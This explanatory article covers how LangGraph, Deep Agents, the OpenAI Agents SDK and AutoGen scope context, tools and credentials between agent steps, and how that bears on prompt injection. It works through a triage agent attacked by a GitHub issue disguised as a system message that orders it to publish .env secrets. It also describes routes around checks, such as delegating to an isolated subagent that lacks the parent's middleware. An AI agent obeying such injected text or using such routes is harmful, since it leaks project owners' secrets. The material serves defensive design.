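# How agent orchestration frameworks scope information between steps, and whether that scoping makes agents safer

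## What does it mean for information to be in scope in an agent workflow?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file, query a database or post a message on its own, so developers surround it with code that sends it text, reads the reply and carries out any action the reply requests. An agent is a model in this arrangement that keeps choosing actions until it has finished a task. An orchestration framework supplies the surrounding code. It runs a workflow in which each step is a model call, a tool call or a plain function, and it carries data between steps.

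The scope of a step is the information it can read at a given moment. Not every step needs all the data, and developers usually narrow the scope for practical reasons, since a shorter prompt costs less and gives the model less to get confused by. Whether this also stops an attacker or a misbehaving model is a separate question, and answering it requires being clear about what "scope" means, because people use the word for several different things.

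### The agent loop

*LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025), from LangChain, the company behind these two widely used frameworks, describes the basic cycle. The developer first picks a model and gives it a prompt and some tools, which are functions with a name, a description and arguments that the model can fill in. The code then sends a request to the model. If the model replies with a final answer, the run ends. If it replies with a tool call, which is structured text naming a function and its arguments, the code runs that function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.

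The model writes requests but doesn't execute them, and its only information about what happened is the text that comes back. In each call, it can work only from its context window, which is the text it receives in that call: the developer's instructions, the history so far and the tool results.

An agent needs many steps to finish one task because each choice depends on something the model has not yet read. An agent that handles a bug report must read the report before it can guess which file is at fault, and it must read the file before it can suggest a fix. Agents therefore alternate between model calls and tool calls, as LangChain's *Context Engineering* (2025) describes, and use the feedback from each tool to choose the next step. Some runs last hundreds of turns, and the accumulated tool results can overflow the context window, raise the cost or make the model perform worse. Most scoping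 features are meant to solve this problem.

### LangChain and LangGraph

Harrison Chase released LangChain in October 2022. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls that it began as a side project of perhaps 800 lines of Python. The "chain" in the name is what LangChain's *Philosophy* defines as a predetermined sequence of steps, such as retrieving documents and then generating an answer from them. The developer sets the order of those steps. In December 2022, LangChain added general-purpose agents, in which the model's output determines which tool runs next.

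By the summer of 2023, developers were complaining that the package's convenient interfaces got in their way when they tried to customise them. Chase writes that they wanted more control. In response, the company launched LangGraph in early 2024, promising "no hidden prompts, no hidden context engineering". A LangGraph developer defines the workflow as a graph whose nodes are the steps. The steps share a state object, which holds the data that the workflow updates as it runs.

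LangChain's standard agent has run on LangGraph since both reached version 1.0 in October 2025. Runkle (2026), in *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph*, calls LangGraph the runtime and LangChain the framework, and adds a third product, Deep Agents, which bundles the same agent loop with a file system, memory and subagents (agents that another agent calls to do part of a task). The three differ in how much the developer decides in advance. Runkle's example for LangGraph is a pipeline for rental applications in which a model extracts income, credit and rental history from the documents, and fixed code scores and decides each application. That model has no tools, while the agent in the next example has four.

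### An agent that triages GitHub issues

GitHub is a website where software projects keep their code in repositories, and where members of the public can report a bug in a public project by opening an "issue". Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) works through a routine agent that reads a project's issues, classifies them and sometimes replies. It has these tools:

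- `read_issue` fetches the text of an issue.
- `read_file` returns a file from the repository, so that the agent can quote the relevant source code.
- `write_file` changes a file, and is there so that the agent can patch obvious typos.
- `post_comment` publishes a reply under the issue.

Microsoft wrote the example for its Agent Framework, but other frameworks, such as LangGraph, could run the same agent. Real projects use similar agents. According to *Clinejection*, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, added one in December 2025 and ran it with broad privileges. The AI Incident Database lists a reported attack through that agent that ended with an unauthorised software release in February 2026.

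A single run of the triage agent involves much more information than the issue itself. The table is based on an ordinary build, in which the tools run as normal functions alongside the framework.

| Item | What the model reads | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | All of it, once `read_issue` returns it | All of it |
| Repository files, including `.env` | Only the files that `read_file` returns | Every file that the tool's process can open |
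| The GitHub access token | Nothing, unless code copies it into the prompt | The whole token, which the tools need in order to work |
| Conversation history | As much as the code includes in this call | All of it |
| Saved state | Only the fields that code copies into the prompt | Every field |
| Long-term store, with notes from earlier runs | Only what code or a tool retrieves | Whatever the store's access rules permit |

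Developers commonly keep passwords and keys in the `.env` file, shown in the second row. The agent's code can reach both this file and the access token in the third row, which is also a secret. The code can use the token for the whole run without the model receiving any of it, whereas the contents of `.env` enter the context window as soon as the model calls `read_file` on the file.

LangChain's documentation calls data like the token "runtime context", which it defines as what the code needs in order to run, such as a user ID or a database connection. The definition expressly excludes the text in the model's prompt. A tool that looks up a customer's orders, for example, needs the customer's ID and a key to the database. LangChain notes that most real tools need more than the arguments the model fills in, so they also use state, the long-term store and runtime context.

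### Three scopes

"In scope" can therefore refer to what the model reads, what the surrounding code can reach, or what actions the step can cause. The third is the step's authority, which depends on its tools and the credentials they use, regardless of what the model has read. A developer can narrow any one of the three without changing the other two, as the triage agent shows.

Suppose the developer shortens the prompt by removing the issue text from the model's messages once the agent has classified the issue. LangChain supports this kind of edit. It distinguishes transient context, which affects a single model call, from persistent context, which the framework saves in state. After a transient edit, the model reads less, but the issue text is still in state, where tools can read it, and `write_file` works as before. The model can also call `read_issue` again to get the text back.

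Suppose the developer leaves the prompt unchanged but restricts `read_file` to files in the source-code folder. The tool can no longer fetch `.env`, but the model still reads whatever a stranger wrote in the issue, and the agent can still overwrite files and publish comments.

Removing `write_file` reduces the agent's authority because the agent can no longer change the project. But if `read_file` can open the same files as before, the model can still request `.env` and post its contents publicly with `post_comment`.

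The independence is limited because a tool's result goes into the context window, so the code's reach sets an outer bound on what the model may read later in the run. Tool descriptions also cause some confusion. The description is text for the model, while the function and its credentials determine what the agent can do. A developer who rewrites the description of `write_file` to read "for typos only" changes only what the model reads. The function will still accept any path and any content. LangChain states in its reference for Deep Agents that the agent can do anything its tools allow, and that developers should enforce limits in the tools or in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) rather than expect the model to police itself.

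### Prompt injection

Anyone can write the text that `read_issue` returns. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in data a model will read and the model follows it as an instruction. In Microsoft's example, the attacker files a plausible bug report that includes an instruction, disguised as a system message, to post the contents of `.env` in a public reply.

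The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the way developers build applications. He says they join their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the reply as if a robust boundary had separated the two. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries are a proper fix for that attack because the application sends the command and the values separately, and the database engine never interprets a value as a command.

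Prompts have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far, and the developer's instructions and the stranger's bug report are both part of that one sequence. Developers can mark the untrusted part with delimiters or labels, and companies can train models to give more weight to marked instructions. These measures help, but surveys consider them partial. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the training as reducing the risk, not removing it, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The model has to learn to respect a label, and what it has learned can fail on text unlike its training data.

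*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, makes a stronger claim and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures. It argues that instructions and data pass through the same embedding, the function that turns each token into a list of numbers before the model processes it, so there is no guarantee that only genuine instructions control the model's behaviour. The claimed result applies to models without an enforced separation between control and data. Whether anyone can build such a separation into a useful model is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

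There is a practical case for caution even without the proof. If a separation holds only with some probability, some inputs break it, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an attacker can run an optimiser to search for them. A low average failure rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is measured on inputs that weren't chosen to cause failures.

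Even a model that could tell instructions from data perfectly would still be vulnerable. Hostile data can do harm without being treated as an instruction, for example through the arguments of a tool call, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also argues. An attacker might file a bug report that deliberately gives the wrong line of code for the typo. The triage agent would then pass a damaging edit to `write_file` while following only its developer's instructions.

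### What makes a limit a security boundary

Operating systems faced a version of this problem long before agents did, and their vocabulary is useful here. Microsoft's criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch define a security boundary as a logical separation between domains with different levels of trust. The standard example is the boundary between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. However badly it behaves, a program without administrator rights must not be able to tamper with the kernel. If a flaw lets a program cross this boundary and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to fix it.

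Microsoft makes no such promise for other protections, which it calls defence-in-depth features. These make attacks harder but have limits by design. The Windows prompt that asks for consent before a system-wide change is one of these features. Microsoft also lists components that people often mistake for boundaries. One is a type of container that separates the resources of different applications but is unsuitable when an application may be hostile. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft names it as one.

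Once an agent's model has read text from a stranger, the model itself is untrusted. A limit on the agent is then a security boundary only if it holds whatever the model decides to do, which requires something other than the model to enforce it. A sentence in the triage agent's prompt that forbids opening `.env` fails this test because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains from experience with its own agents, instructions and training affect what an agent tends to do but not what it is able to do. A check inside `read_file` that rejects every path outside the source-code folder can pass, since the model can't override it. The check must still be correct, and Anthropic warns that a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the code has to resolve links before it validates the path. Every other tool that can return the same file also needs a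 check.

David C relays a rule for how much such a boundary should permit, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger on GitHub can open an issue and comment on it, but cannot edit the project's files or read its secrets. By this rule, the triage agent should lose `write_file` and its access to `.env` as soon as it reads the stranger's issue.

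Most control over what a model reads began with a more modest purpose than security. LangChain presents the choice of prompt content as a matter of reliability and cost. The model may still be able to fetch a trimmed message with one tool call, which doesn't matter for those purposes but matters greatly when defending against an attacker. Withholding information from the model can create a security boundary, but only when code also blocks every way the model could request it. The clearest example is a credential kept outside the agent's sandbox. Anthropic observes that the agent cannot leak it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

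## How do LangChain and LangGraph decide what each step can see?

LangGraph keeps a workflow's data in one shared state. The developer declares which parts each step needs, up to the whole state, and LangGraph filters the state to match before calling the step's function. LangChain's standard agent is built on LangGraph and adds hooks that let code edit each request to the model. Deep Agents adds subagents. A subagent's model can start with an almost empty context window, but its tools can still access much of what the parent agent's tools can.

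### State, channels and reducers

A LangGraph developer starts with a schema that lists the state's keys and the type of value each holds. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, each key has its own channel, a named slot with a value and a rule for merging updates into it. In the triage agent, the keys might be `issue_text`, `label` and `messages`, which holds the conversation history.

A node is a function that receives the state and returns only the keys it changes. LangGraph merges each returned value through a reducer, which takes two arguments:

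new value = reducer(current value, update)

The default reducer replaces a key's current value with the update, but developers can attach a different reducer to any key. Suppose the state is `{"foo": 1, "bar": ["hi"]}` and a node returns `{"bar": ["bye"]}`. Under the default reducer, `bar` becomes `["bye"]`. Under Python's `operator.add`, which joins two lists, `bar` becomes `["hi", "bye"]`. In both cases `foo` stays at 1 because the node didn't return it.

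A key's reducer affects how long information stays in scope. If the reducer for `issue_text` overwrites the old value, the second issue replaces the first. The reducer for a `messages` key normally appends, so the text of the first issue is still in scope when the agent reads the tenth. LangChain supplies the `add_messages` reducer for this key, which appends new messages and replaces an old one when the update carries the same ID.

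A node can't clear an appending key by returning an empty list, because the reducer adds that list to the old one and leaves the old one unchanged. The developer has to wrap the empty list in `Overwrite`, which bypasses the reducer. If someone tried to drop a suspicious issue by returning a plain empty list, the issue would stay in place for every later node.

### Super-steps and checkpoints

LangGraph runs a graph in rounds called super-steps, a design it takes from Pregel, Google's system for processing large graphs. A node becomes active when input arrives along one of its edges. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while sequential nodes run in separate ones. The run ends when no nodes are active and no messages are in transit.

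Parallel nodes don't see each other's updates, because LangGraph merges updates only when the super-step ends. If two nodes write to the same key, a reducer such as `operator.add` keeps both values. Without a custom reducer, LangGraph raises an error instead of choosing one value, according to codehalwell's *StateGraph*, a third-party guide.

Nodes normally all read from the same shared state, but a developer can use `Send` to run one node several times in parallel, each with its own input. A triage workflow could use it to classify ten issues at once. Each model call would receive only one issue, so a stranger's text in that issue couldn't influence the labels of the other nine. A reducer would then collect the ten labels into a list.

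The state persists after a run if the developer adds a checkpointer, which saves a copy at every super-step boundary. LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives an example of a two-node graph that produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. By default, each checkpoint holds the full value of every channel. Checkpoints belong to a thread, which the application identifies with an ID, and a new run on the same thread starts from the saved state.

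The choice of thread therefore also determines what a step can see. If the triage agent uses one thread for a whole repository, Monday's issues are still in `messages` on Tuesday. Opening a new thread for each issue keeps earlier issues out. Deleting text from the current state does not remove it from the thread's history because, according to LangChain, editing the state creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged.

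### Input, output and private schemas

By default, every LangGraph node receives the full state, and the graph accepts and returns the full state. Developers can define input and output schemas to limit what a caller may pass in and what it gets back. They can also declare an input type for a node, so that LangGraph passes it only the keys in that type. Keys that internal nodes share are private if they appear in neither the graph's input nor its output.

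LangChain's *How to pass private state between nodes* shows the filtering in a small graph of three nodes that run in sequence. The public state has a single key, `a`, which the caller sets to "set at start" when starting the run. The first node returns a key called `private_data`, which is not in the public schema. The second node's input type lists only `private_data`, and the third node's lists only `a`.

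| Super-step | Node | Reads | Writes | Channels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (input) | – | `a` = "set at start" | `a` = "set at start" |
| 1 | `node_1` | `a` = "set at start" | `private_data` = "set by node_1" | `a` = "set at start", `private_data` = "set by node_1" |
| 2 | `node_2` | `private_data` = "set by node_1" | `a` = "set by node_2" | `a` = "set by node_2", `private_data` = "set by node_1" |
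| 3 | `node_3` | `a` = "set by node_2" | `a` = "set by node_3" | `a` = "set by node_3", `private_data` = "set by node_1" |

The caller receives only `a`, with the value "set by node_3". `node_2` prints an input without `a`, even though `a` is public, and `node_3` prints an input without `private_data`. But the private value is still in its channel at the end because no node has overwritten it. A checkpointer would save it, and LangGraph includes private keys in streamed output by default.

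Each node's declared input type determines which data it receives. `node_2` receives `private_data` because its input type includes that key. If a developer added the key to the input type of `node_3`, LangGraph would pass the data there too, without requiring separate permission. This offers little protection against a careless developer, but it does protect against a misbehaving model, which can't edit the type of the function that calls it. If the model in `node_3` has no tools, and the function builds its prompt only from `a`, the model cannot obtain `private_data`, whatever it replies.

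That guarantee covers only the state. A node's function can also accept a `runtime` argument, which gives it access to the runtime context and the long-term store. LangGraph doesn't filter either of these by the node's input type.

Writes have no equivalent filter. LangChain states that a node can write to any channel in the graph, including channels outside its declared input. The function that calls a model therefore determines what the model can put into the state. Suppose `node_1` fetches a GitHub issue, `node_2` asks a model to classify it, and `node_3` asks another model to write the public reply. If `node_2` checks the classifier's answer against a fixed list of labels, the second model can receive only one of those labels. Without that check, `node_2` copies the answer into `a` as is, and the second model receives any text that a stranger got the first model to write.

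The schema would not catch a malicious string in `a`, because it only requires `a` to be a string. LangGraph developers usually define schemas with a `TypedDict`, a Python type that doesn't check values while the program runs. LangChain recommends a Pydantic model for developers who need validation, and such a model could restrict `a` to the permitted labels.

### Subgraphs

A graph can be a node inside another graph, and LangChain recommends these subgraphs for building multi-agent systems. It says the way a subgraph and its parent exchange data depends on whether their schemas share any keys.

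If a parent graph and its subgraph share state keys, the developer adds the subgraph directly as a node, and it reads from and writes to the parent's channels without further code. Agents often communicate this way through a shared `messages` key. Each agent can then read the others' messages, including any hostile text that one of them brought in.

If the schemas share no keys, the developer writes a wrapper, a node function that translates the parent's state into the subgraph's input, runs the subgraph, and translates the result back. LangChain suggests using a wrapper to give each agent a private message history. The wrapper is ordinary code, so the developer can easily add checks to it. For example, a wrapper around a subgraph that reads issues could pass in an issue number and accept back only a label. A reviewer still has to read the nodes inside the subgraph, because one can return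 a `Command` that updates the parent's state and routes control to one of the parent's nodes.

The developer also uses the subgraph's `checkpointer` setting to decide whether it keeps its own data between calls. In LangChain's example, a customer support bot calls on a billing expert, which could either keep the customer's earlier questions or start fresh each time.

| Mode | Setting | What carries over between calls | Limits |
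|---|---|---|---|
| Per invocation (the default) | omitted, or `None` | Nothing | No memory of earlier calls |
| Per thread | `True` | History and data from earlier calls on the same thread | Parallel calls to the same subgraph conflict |
| Stateless | `False` | Nothing | Cannot pause for a human or resume after a crash |

In both the per-invocation and stateless modes, the model begins each call with nothing from the last one. Of the two, only the per-invocation mode saves checkpoints. It uses the parent's checkpointer during a call, so the subgraph can stop for human approval and continue afterwards, and the subgraph's data ends up in the saved checkpoints.

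In per-thread mode, a subgraph keeps its history between calls, so it sees more over time. If the billing expert reads a hostile message in its first call, that message is still in its history in the fifth. LangChain advises against running such a subgraph twice at once, because both calls write their checkpoints to the same place.

LangGraph can show developers a subgraph's state only if the subgraph is a node or runs inside a node function. It can't show the state of a subgraph that runs inside a tool, which is how main agents usually call subagents.

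### Middleware

LangChain's standard agent comes with a ready-made loop of model calls and tool calls, so developers don't need to lay out nodes and edges. Middleware is code that hooks into this loop. Some hooks run before or after each model call, and others wrap a model call or tool call and can change its input or output.

The main hook for temporary changes is `wrap_model_call`. It receives the request before it reaches the model and can alter the messages, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools or the required answer format. The changes last for one call, so a hook that removes the issue text has to do so on every call.

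Persistent changes rewrite the state itself, and developers usually make them in hooks such as `before_model` and `after_model`. But `wrap_model_call` can also return a command that updates the state, so a hook's name doesn't reliably indicate whether its changes persist.

Summarization is the standard example of a persistent change. When a conversation exceeds a token limit, LangChain's `SummarizationMiddleware` asks a model to summarize the older messages, replaces them in the state with the summary, and keeps the recent ones word for word. In later steps, both the model and any tools that read `messages` from the state get the summary in place of the older messages, though earlier checkpoints may still contain the full text. An injected instruction can survive this process because the model that writes the summary reads the instruction and may include it.

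Deep Agents includes middleware with the same name, but according to LangChain's *Context engineering in Deep Agents*, this version changes the messages sent to the model and leaves `messages` in the state intact, so that developers can replay and evaluate the run. It starts summarizing when the conversation reaches 85% of the model's input limit, and it keeps recent messages totaling about 10% of that limit. It also writes a text copy of the original conversation to the agent's file system, where the agent can search for details the summary left out.

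A related feature, offloading, handles single large items. When a tool returns more than 20,000 tokens, Deep Agents saves the result to a file and gives the model the path and the first ten lines. With both features, the model starts the next call with less text and can retrieve the rest by searching the files.

Middleware can also limit which tools the model may request, and LangChain suggests basing the limits on the user's permissions or the stage of the conversation. The triage agent's developer could follow David C's rule with a hook that drops `write_file` from every request once a stranger's issue is in the history. It would be prudent to make `write_file` itself reject calls from then on too, because the hook only edits the request to the model and the agent still has the function.

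### State, store and runtime context

Besides the state, a LangGraph workflow can keep data in a long-term store and in runtime context. LangChain distinguishes the three by whether the data can change during a run and how long it lasts.

| | State | Store | Runtime context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change during a run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasts for | One run, or one thread with a checkpointer | Many conversations | One run |
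| Typical contents | Conversation history, intermediate results | User preferences, facts from earlier conversations | User ID, API key, database connection |
| In the triage agent | Issue text and label | Notes on earlier issues | GitHub access token |
| Reaches the model | Messages by default, other keys when code adds them | When code or a tool retrieves it | When code adds it |

The application passes in runtime context when it starts a run. Tools receive it through a `runtime` argument that the framework fills in and the model cannot set. In one of LangChain's examples, a tool called `fetch_user_data` takes a query from the model and the user's ID from the runtime context. The model can therefore request any data about the current user but cannot select a different user.

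Another example in the same guide, the tool `search_orders`, lacks this protection because it takes the user's ID as an ordinary argument, which the model supplies. The example is meant to show how to write a clear tool description, and LangChain leaves the function's body empty. If a developer filled in the body without checking the ID against the one in runtime context, injected text could lead the model to look up someone else's orders.

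Code can copy runtime context into the prompt. LangChain describes a prompt that tells the model it has admin access or read-only access, depending on the user's role. Like a tool description, this text changes only what the model reads. The credentials stay the same unless the application passes in different ones.

The store scopes data by namespace, which works like a folder. LangChain notes that Deep Agents keeps an agent's files in the state by default, so they last for one thread. To keep some of them longer, a developer routes a path such as `/memories/` to the store and provides a function that returns the namespace. In LangChain's sample code, that function returns the fixed name "memories" for every run, and the system prompt includes an instruction to save users' preferences in a file there. If a developer copied this code unchanged into a product with many users, all of them would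 share one preferences file. To give each user a separate file, the developer has to build the namespace from the user's ID.

### Isolated and forked subagents

The main agent in Deep Agents delegates work by calling a tool named `task` with a subagent's name and a task description. The framework runs the subagent in its own loop of model and tool calls, then returns the final answer to the main agent as a tool result. LangChain's *Subagents* presents this as a solution to "context bloat", because the main model receives one answer instead of the dozens of tool results used to produce it.

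Subagents originally always started with a fresh context window. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026), published on LangChain's blog in September, announced a second option. Developers now set each subagent's mode to "isolated", the default, or "fork", which was still in beta that autumn.

LangChain illustrates the difference with a code review. A user asks the main agent to review a proposed change, and the agent finds that the program writes session tokens to its logs in plain text and doesn't check whether they have expired. When the user asks for review comments, the agent delegates the job with the instruction to draft comments for "the two issues found above".

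An isolated subagent's model receives that instruction, its own system prompt and its tool descriptions. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation that "above" refers to, so it has to read the change and look for the problems again. A forked subagent's model receives the whole conversation: the user's request, the text of the change, the two findings and the follow-up. Deep Agents replaces the last message, in which the main agent called `task`, with the task description and a short preamble identifying the model as the subagent. If summarization has already shortened the main agent's history, the fork gets the shortened version.

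Bengre and Curme recommend forking for workers that continue the main agent's work, such as fixing a bug it has diagnosed. They recommend isolation for researchers with self-contained questions and for reviewers, which could otherwise be swayed by the main agent's opinion of its own work. They also argue that forking can save money, because model providers charge less for a prompt whose opening they have recently processed, but they give no measurements.

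One of their examples sets what a subagent can read separately from what it can do. A "memorizer" subagent forks, so it reads the entire conversation to pick out facts worth keeping, but its permission rules block it from writing anything to the file system.

The mode changes less of a subagent's configuration than the names suggest. These are the defaults, most of which a developer can override:

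| | Isolated | Forked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | None | The parent's current history |
| System prompt | Its own | The parent's, with optional additions |
| Parent's tools | Inherits | Inherits |
| File permission rules | Inherits | Inherits |
| Human approval for certain tools | Inherits | Inherits |
| Parent's custom middleware | Does not inherit | Inherits |
| Runtime context | Same as the parent's | Same as the parent's |
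| Can call other subagents | Yes | No |

In the triage agent, a subagent forked after the main agent has read a stranger's issue sees that issue too. An isolated subagent doesn't see the hostile text unless the main model repeats it in the task description. The framework can't reliably prevent that, because the main model writes the description after reading the issue.

### What an isolated subagent can still reach

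Runtime context goes to every subagent in both modes. When an application starts the main agent with a user ID and an API key, each subagent run receives both values. LangChain offers this as a convenience, since a tool inside a research subagent can fetch the current user's data without anyone passing the ID along. The subagent's tools can use the ID and the key, although its model doesn't see either.

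Every subagent receives the whole runtime context, and developers cannot pass it only part. LangChain suggests prefixing settings meant for one subagent with its name, as in `researcher:max_depth`, but the prefix only prevents confusion between names. If the triage agent's GitHub token is in the runtime context, every tool in every subagent can use it with its full permissions.

A shared tool can check which agent is calling it, because the framework attaches the agent's name to each run as metadata. In LangChain's example, a lookup tool applies stricter rules when the caller is the fact-checker. A tool could use the same check to refuse a call. Because the framework sets the name, the subagent's model can't change it by writing persuasive text.

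An isolated subagent also inherits all the tools the developer gave the parent, unless its definition lists its own. In the triage example, a subagent added only to read issues would also get `write_file` and `post_comment`. A custom list replaces the inherited tools but not the built-in file tools, which come from middleware and need a separate restriction. A "researcher" whose list contains only web search may therefore still be able to read and write files.

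A subagent that starts without the main agent's conversation can sometimes read it from shared files. LangChain recommends that subagents save bulky results to files for the main agent to read, which requires a file system that both can use. Deep Agents also uses that file system to store offloaded tool results and the text copy of the conversation that it makes when it summarises. The subagent can open these files if the permission rules it inherits allow those paths.

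The subagent may also receive some of the parent's state. In the post *How to pass custom state to a subagent*, forum user QwQzy quoted a line of source code that gives the subagent every key in the parent's state except those on an exclusion list. The code may have changed, since the post dates from before Deep Agents accepted custom state schemas. But the current guides also suggest that some state is shared. Subagents that a developer defines by listing their settings inherit the parent's schema. LangChain also mentions that when a subagent stops with a refusal error, the parent doesn't receive the subagent's state changes, which implies that it normally does.

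Custom middleware is the item most likely to surprise a developer who cares about security, because isolated subagents don't inherit it. Suppose the developer enforces the rule against opening `.env` with middleware that inspects every call to `read_file`. The check stops the main agent, but an isolated subagent inherits `read_file` without the check, so the main agent could get the file by delegating the request. A forked subagent would inherit the check and be blocked. The isolated subagent therefore sees less context than the forked one but can open a file that the forked one can't. A developer might not notice this, because Deep Agents automatically adds a general-purpose subagent unless someone turns it off.

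A check inside the `read_file` function avoids the problem because it applies to any agent that has the function. Subagents also inherit the parent's file permission rules by default, but here too an override can remove them, because a subagent's own rules replace the parent's entirely. A developer who gives a subagent one new rule about the documentation folder also drops the parent's rule against `.env`, unless they repeat it.

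Isolation reliably keeps the parent's text and the subagent's text separate at the start of a task. The framework builds the message list, so an isolated subagent's model starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent's model never receives the subagent's intermediate tool results. The triage agent could benefit if a subagent read the issue and returned a label, because the main model, which has access to `write_file`, would never have to read the stranger's words.

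By default, the subagent's last message returns to the parent as free text, which can contain an instruction, and the subagent has its inherited tools available when it reads the issue. A developer can replace the free text with LangChain's structured response, using a schema that permits only a fixed set of labels. They can also build the subagent as a separate LangGraph graph, which Deep Agents uses as provided, and give it `read_issue` as its only tool. That tool's code could still read any token in the runtime context, but the subagent's model would have no tool for editing files or publishing comments.

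## How do the defaults of other frameworks differ?

A developer can connect two agents without deciding what the second one should read. The framework's default then settles the question, and the defaults fall into four patterns:

- In a shared transcript, all the agents read one running conversation. Microsoft's AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit work this way.
- In a transcript passed at handoff, one agent works alone until it transfers the conversation, and the next agent receives everything so far. This is the default in the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit).
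- With a task description only, the next agent starts fresh and reads a brief that the first agent's model wrote. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK does this, as do isolated subagents in Deep Agents.
- With declared fields only, the next step receives values that the developer named in advance, like a LangGraph node with its own input type. CrewAI comes closest to this.

Most of these frameworks support more than one pattern, so a developer who switches between features can accidentally change what an agent reads.

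### What an OpenAI handoff passes on

The OpenAI Agents SDK presents a handoff to the model as a tool. If a developer registers an agent named Refund Agent, the tool is called `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls it, the SDK makes Refund Agent the current agent and continues the loop of model and tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*.

The new agent has its own instructions and tools. It also sees the entire previous conversation, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. That includes the results of tools that the new agent doesn't have. OpenAI documents the same default for the TypeScript version of the SDK.

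A developer can give a handoff an `input_type`, a schema for data that the model fills in when it calls the handoff tool, such as a reason and a priority. The SDK passes these fields to a callback function, which might log them. The next agent still receives the full history, not just these fields.

OpenAI briefly changed the form of that history. In November 2025, version 0.6.0 began collapsing the earlier conversation into a single message at each handoff. OpenAI said in the release notes that it had evaluated the change and thought it worked better, but advised developers to test their agents before upgrading. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that version 0.7.0 made this "nested" history optional again. OpenAI's *Run Config* now sets `nest_handoff_history` to `False` and calls the feature an opt-in beta, so the documented default is again the raw transcript. Because OpenAI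 reversed this default after one minor version, developers who depend on either behaviour have good reason to set the option explicitly.

Nesting narrows scope less than it might seem to. OpenAI calls the collapsed message a summary, but ordinary code assembles it without a model condensing the text. The source code in OpenAI's *Handoffs* reference gathers the old history and all the new items except tool-approval records, then passes them to the function that builds the message. With nesting on, a hostile instruction in a tool result can therefore reach the next model inside a message with the assistant's role, which makes it harder to tell that a stranger wrote it.

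### Handoff filters

Developers can change what the next agent reads by writing an input filter. This function receives the conversation in three parts: the history from before the run, the items from before the current agent's turn, and the items from the current turn, including the handoff itself. It returns an edited version, which the SDK uses to build the next agent's input. OpenAI supplies a ready-made filter, `remove_all_tools`, which strips tool calls and their results from the history.

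That filter would remove the text of a GitHub issue that the triage agent fetched with `read_issue`, but not any passage the agent quoted in its own reply, because the reply is an ordinary message. A stricter filter could replace the whole history with one message containing the issue number and a label from a fixed list. This would make the handoff follow the declared-fields pattern, but would require some code for each handoff.

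The SDK also lets a filter remove text from the next model's input while keeping it in the session, which is the saved conversation. OpenAI provides this so that developers can remove duplicates from the input and still have a complete record. But the SDK loads the session's history before each new run, so text that a filter hid from the second agent may return to the model's input when the user asks a follow-up question.

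Developers can set one filter for all handoffs in a run, but a filter on an individual handoff replaces it. If the run-wide filter removes customers' addresses and someone later gives the billing handoff its own filter to shorten long histories, the billing agent will see the addresses unless the new filter also removes them. A general rule is safer in `call_model_input_filter`, a hook that runs immediately before every model call by any agent. OpenAI suggests using it to redact sensitive data, and its example keeps only the last five items of the conversation.

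Local filters also cannot rewrite the history when OpenAI's servers store the conversation, because the application then sends only an ID and the new material. The SDK raises an error if a handoff in such a run has an input filter, which is better than letting the developer believe the filter worked.

OpenAI's input and output guardrails don't check what one agent passes to another at a handoff. Input guardrails apply only to the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails apply only to the agent that produces the final answer. For checks inside the workflow, OpenAI recommends tool guardrails, which run before and after each call to a custom function.

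### Local context in the OpenAI SDK

The SDK's counterpart to LangGraph's runtime context is the run context. OpenAI's *Context management* explains that the SDK never sends this object to the model. Code can write to it during a run, whereas LangGraph's version can't change. Tools belonging to different agents can therefore exchange data through it without either agent's model reading it. If the triage agent's `read_issue` tool saved the issue text there, one of the next agent's tools could return that text even after a filter had removed it from the transcript.

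With `Agent.as_tool()`, the main agent keeps control of the conversation and asks a specialist for help, which OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends when the main agent should remain responsible for the final answer. The specialist receives the input for its task instead of the whole conversation, so its model receives less than it would after a handoff. The developer can also require that input to follow a schema. But OpenAI notes that these nested runs don't get an isolated copy of the application's state by default, so the specialist's tools can use the same state object as the main agent.

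OpenAI also offers subagents as a hosted service, in beta with its GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a root agent creates subagents, each with a bounded task and its own context, to keep unrelated lines of work from interfering with one another. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once.

Here too the separation covers only what the models read, because every subagent can use every tool configured in the request. The application can still restrict which agents use the developer's functions, because it runs those functions itself and OpenAI labels each call with the name of the agent that made it. OpenAI's sample code handles all the agents' calls alike, so the developer has to add that restriction. The separation of text is also incomplete, because an agent can list the others and see the latest task message each has received. If the root agent copies hostile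 text into one subagent's task, another subagent can see it by listing the agents.

### Agents that share a transcript

In the standard group chat of AutoGen, Microsoft's earlier framework, agents take turns, and each agent's reply goes to all the others. Developers can wrap an agent in a `MessageFilterAgent` to limit which messages it receives, for example to the last message from one named agent.

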